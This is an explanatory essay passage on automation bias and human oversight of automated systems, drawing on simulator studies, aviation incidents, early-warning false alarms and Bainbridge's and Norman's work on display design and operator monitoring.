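From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been threats to North America, and none was an attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right all 147 times. These cases therefore show that people can find good reasons to reject a false warning, but not how reliably they tell false warnings from true ones.

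Hart and Goldwater also worried that a real attack might follow a burst of false data, while everyone was still searching for the fault. To measure how well people tell valid information from invalid, researchers have to give them both, which they can do in a simulator.

### People who believe the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two usual forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction.

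In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, eighty students performed a simple simulated flight and monitored reliable gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid caught about 59% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it caught 97%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

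Professional training does not stop people from acting on invalid inputs. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots received a false engine-fire message while the other engine instruments looked normal. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine, and pilots tended to remember supporting signs that had never appeared. The study is old and small, so its percentages are a poor guide to modern cockpits, but it shows that people can act on a false message even with correct information in view.

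The remedy depends on why people make the error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who don't look at readily available contrary evidence from people who know about it and follow the system anyway. A clearer display could help the first group but would do little for the second, so the paper recommends design tools that make users think critically before they accept a recommendation.

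The British Post Office scandal is an extreme case of such deference. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices, according to Kahn and colleagues. Those responsible found it easier to believe in hundreds of thefts than in a software error, despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault.

People can also reject a computer's output for bad reasons. A 2011 law in Kentucky required judges to consult a program that estimated whether defendants would flee or reoffend before trial. Weggemans, citing research by Megan Stevenson, reports that judges would have released 90% of defendants without a money bond if they had followed the program, but they released less than a third that way. Other research found that judges overrode the default recommendation more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. A high rate of overrides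 therefore doesn't show that people are catching errors.

Petrov believed that he didn't pass the alarm on because of his civilian education, and that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have. He may have been right about them, but choosing operators by personality is unlikely to work in general. Weggemans reviews the research and concludes that personality is a poor predictor of who relies on a computer.

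### Watching for something that almost never happens

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and aircraft. She wrote that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours and an operator watches it for 1,800 hours a year, the operator will see a failure about once every five and a half years.

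An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are. Even people who know the risk can stop paying attention. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that he had missed motorway exits while testing Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails or calls, which he acknowledged was "not a recommended use".

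Taking over from an automatic system is also hard. When people controlled plants by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation, and their skills may have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

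She also argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the company can't expect that person to check each decision as it happens. An operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. This limit matters less for invalid inputs, because a person can see that two altimeters differ by 2,000 feet without repeating the autopilot's calculations.

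### Faults that automation hides

Automatic control can conceal a growing problem by correcting for it. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a 1985 incident in which the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot kept the aircraft from turning right until it could no longer compensate. By the time the problem was obvious, the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged.

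The autopilot was correcting a real disturbance, but the same thing happens with an invalid input. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and a heater needs 2.5% of its full power for each degree it keeps the room above that. The thermostat is set to 20 °C, and its sensor's readings gradually drift downwards.

| Sensor error | Temperature on the display | True temperature | Heater power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 °C | 20 °C | 50% |
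| 6 degrees low | 20 °C | 26 °C | 65% |
| 16 degrees low | 20 °C | 36 °C | 90% |
| 20 degrees low | 20 °C | 40 °C | 100% |
| 24 degrees low | 16 °C | 40 °C | 100% |

The displayed temperature stays on target until the heater reaches full power, by which time the room is at 40 °C. The heater's power would have revealed the problem much earlier, but someone would have had to interpret it, because an open window could also raise the power to 65%.

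Norman describes a 1987 flight whose crew noticed such a sign in time. The flight engineer was feeding all three engines from one tank when he saw that the level in another was falling. After he mentioned it, the captain noticed that the autopilot was holding the control wheel to the right. Fuel was pouring from a wing, and the autopilot had been quietly correcting the imbalance. All three crew members could have seen the wheel turn, but none noticed it until the engineer spoke.

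Norman suggests imagining a human co-pilot in the autopilot's place. The co-pilot would probably mention that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the captain would start looking for the reason. Norman concludes that the problem is poor feedback rather than automation itself.

### What a display has to show

Woods, who defined literal-minded automation in a paper with Dekker, calls automation "strong" when it can carry out long sequences of actions without further instructions, and "silent" when it gives people little information about what it is doing and why. A silent autopilot with little power is not very dangerous, because it can't take the aircraft far off course. If a strong system shows people what it is doing and why, they have a chance to intervene. MCAS, which most crews did not know about, was both strong and silent.

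Silence is also hard to interpret when people are used to it. On a commuter flight that crashed at Cape Cod in 1979, the captain was incapacitated and perhaps already dead, but the first officer was used to getting no reply from him. United Airlines had simulated a similar situation by having captains pretend to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other crew members took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and 25% of the simulated flights hit the ground. A stuck sensor poses much the same problem, because people must notice that something has stopped responding.

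To question an input, a person needs to see where it came from, how old it is, and whether the system measured or substituted it. A second source should appear beside it. Bainbridge passes on a suggestion to wire the most important instruments directly to the display, so that they don't depend on the computer they are supposed to check. The missile command posts had a similar arrangement, in which satellite and some radar data reached them without passing through NORAD. NORAD could not see what it was sending them until it added a display for this after June 1980.

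The display should also show how hard the automation is working, compared with normal, and what it will do next. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously" rather than get gradually worse. Adding an alarm for every value doesn't solve this, because the alarms compete for attention. The Roborace operators overlooked a visible NaN because their screens showed too many other values. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to give continual feedback as naturally as a human colleague does.

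### When a person is a useful check

A person is most useful as a check when they have information that the fault has not affected. A second person looking at the same false display adds little. Brown's officials could consult working satellites and radars. The XL Airways crew had no separate measurement of the angle of attack, and would have had to infer from the aircraft's speed and attitude that the vanes had frozen.

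People also need enough time to check an input. NORAD's staff needed minutes to reach a firm conclusion, while the crew of Qantas flight 72 had less than two seconds. Bainbridge says that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When people have a few minutes, a reversible precaution that causes little disruption can protect them while they check, provided that somebody can also end it quickly.

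A person who knows an instrument well knows what a true reading would look like. Petrov knew what an attack should look like and distrusted a new satellite system. The Lufthansa crew had time but lacked this knowledge of their vanes, and they switched off the wrong unit. Training can supply this knowledge, although Bainbridge warns that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. For such faults, she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

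Finally, the person must have the authority to override the system. The people the Post Office prosecuted had good reason to know its figures were wrong, but they could not make anyone act on it. Petrov had to go against his instructions to report a malfunction, and his superiors later reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook. An organisation that wants its staff to question false inputs has to make this part of their job and accept that they will sometimes reject a true reading.
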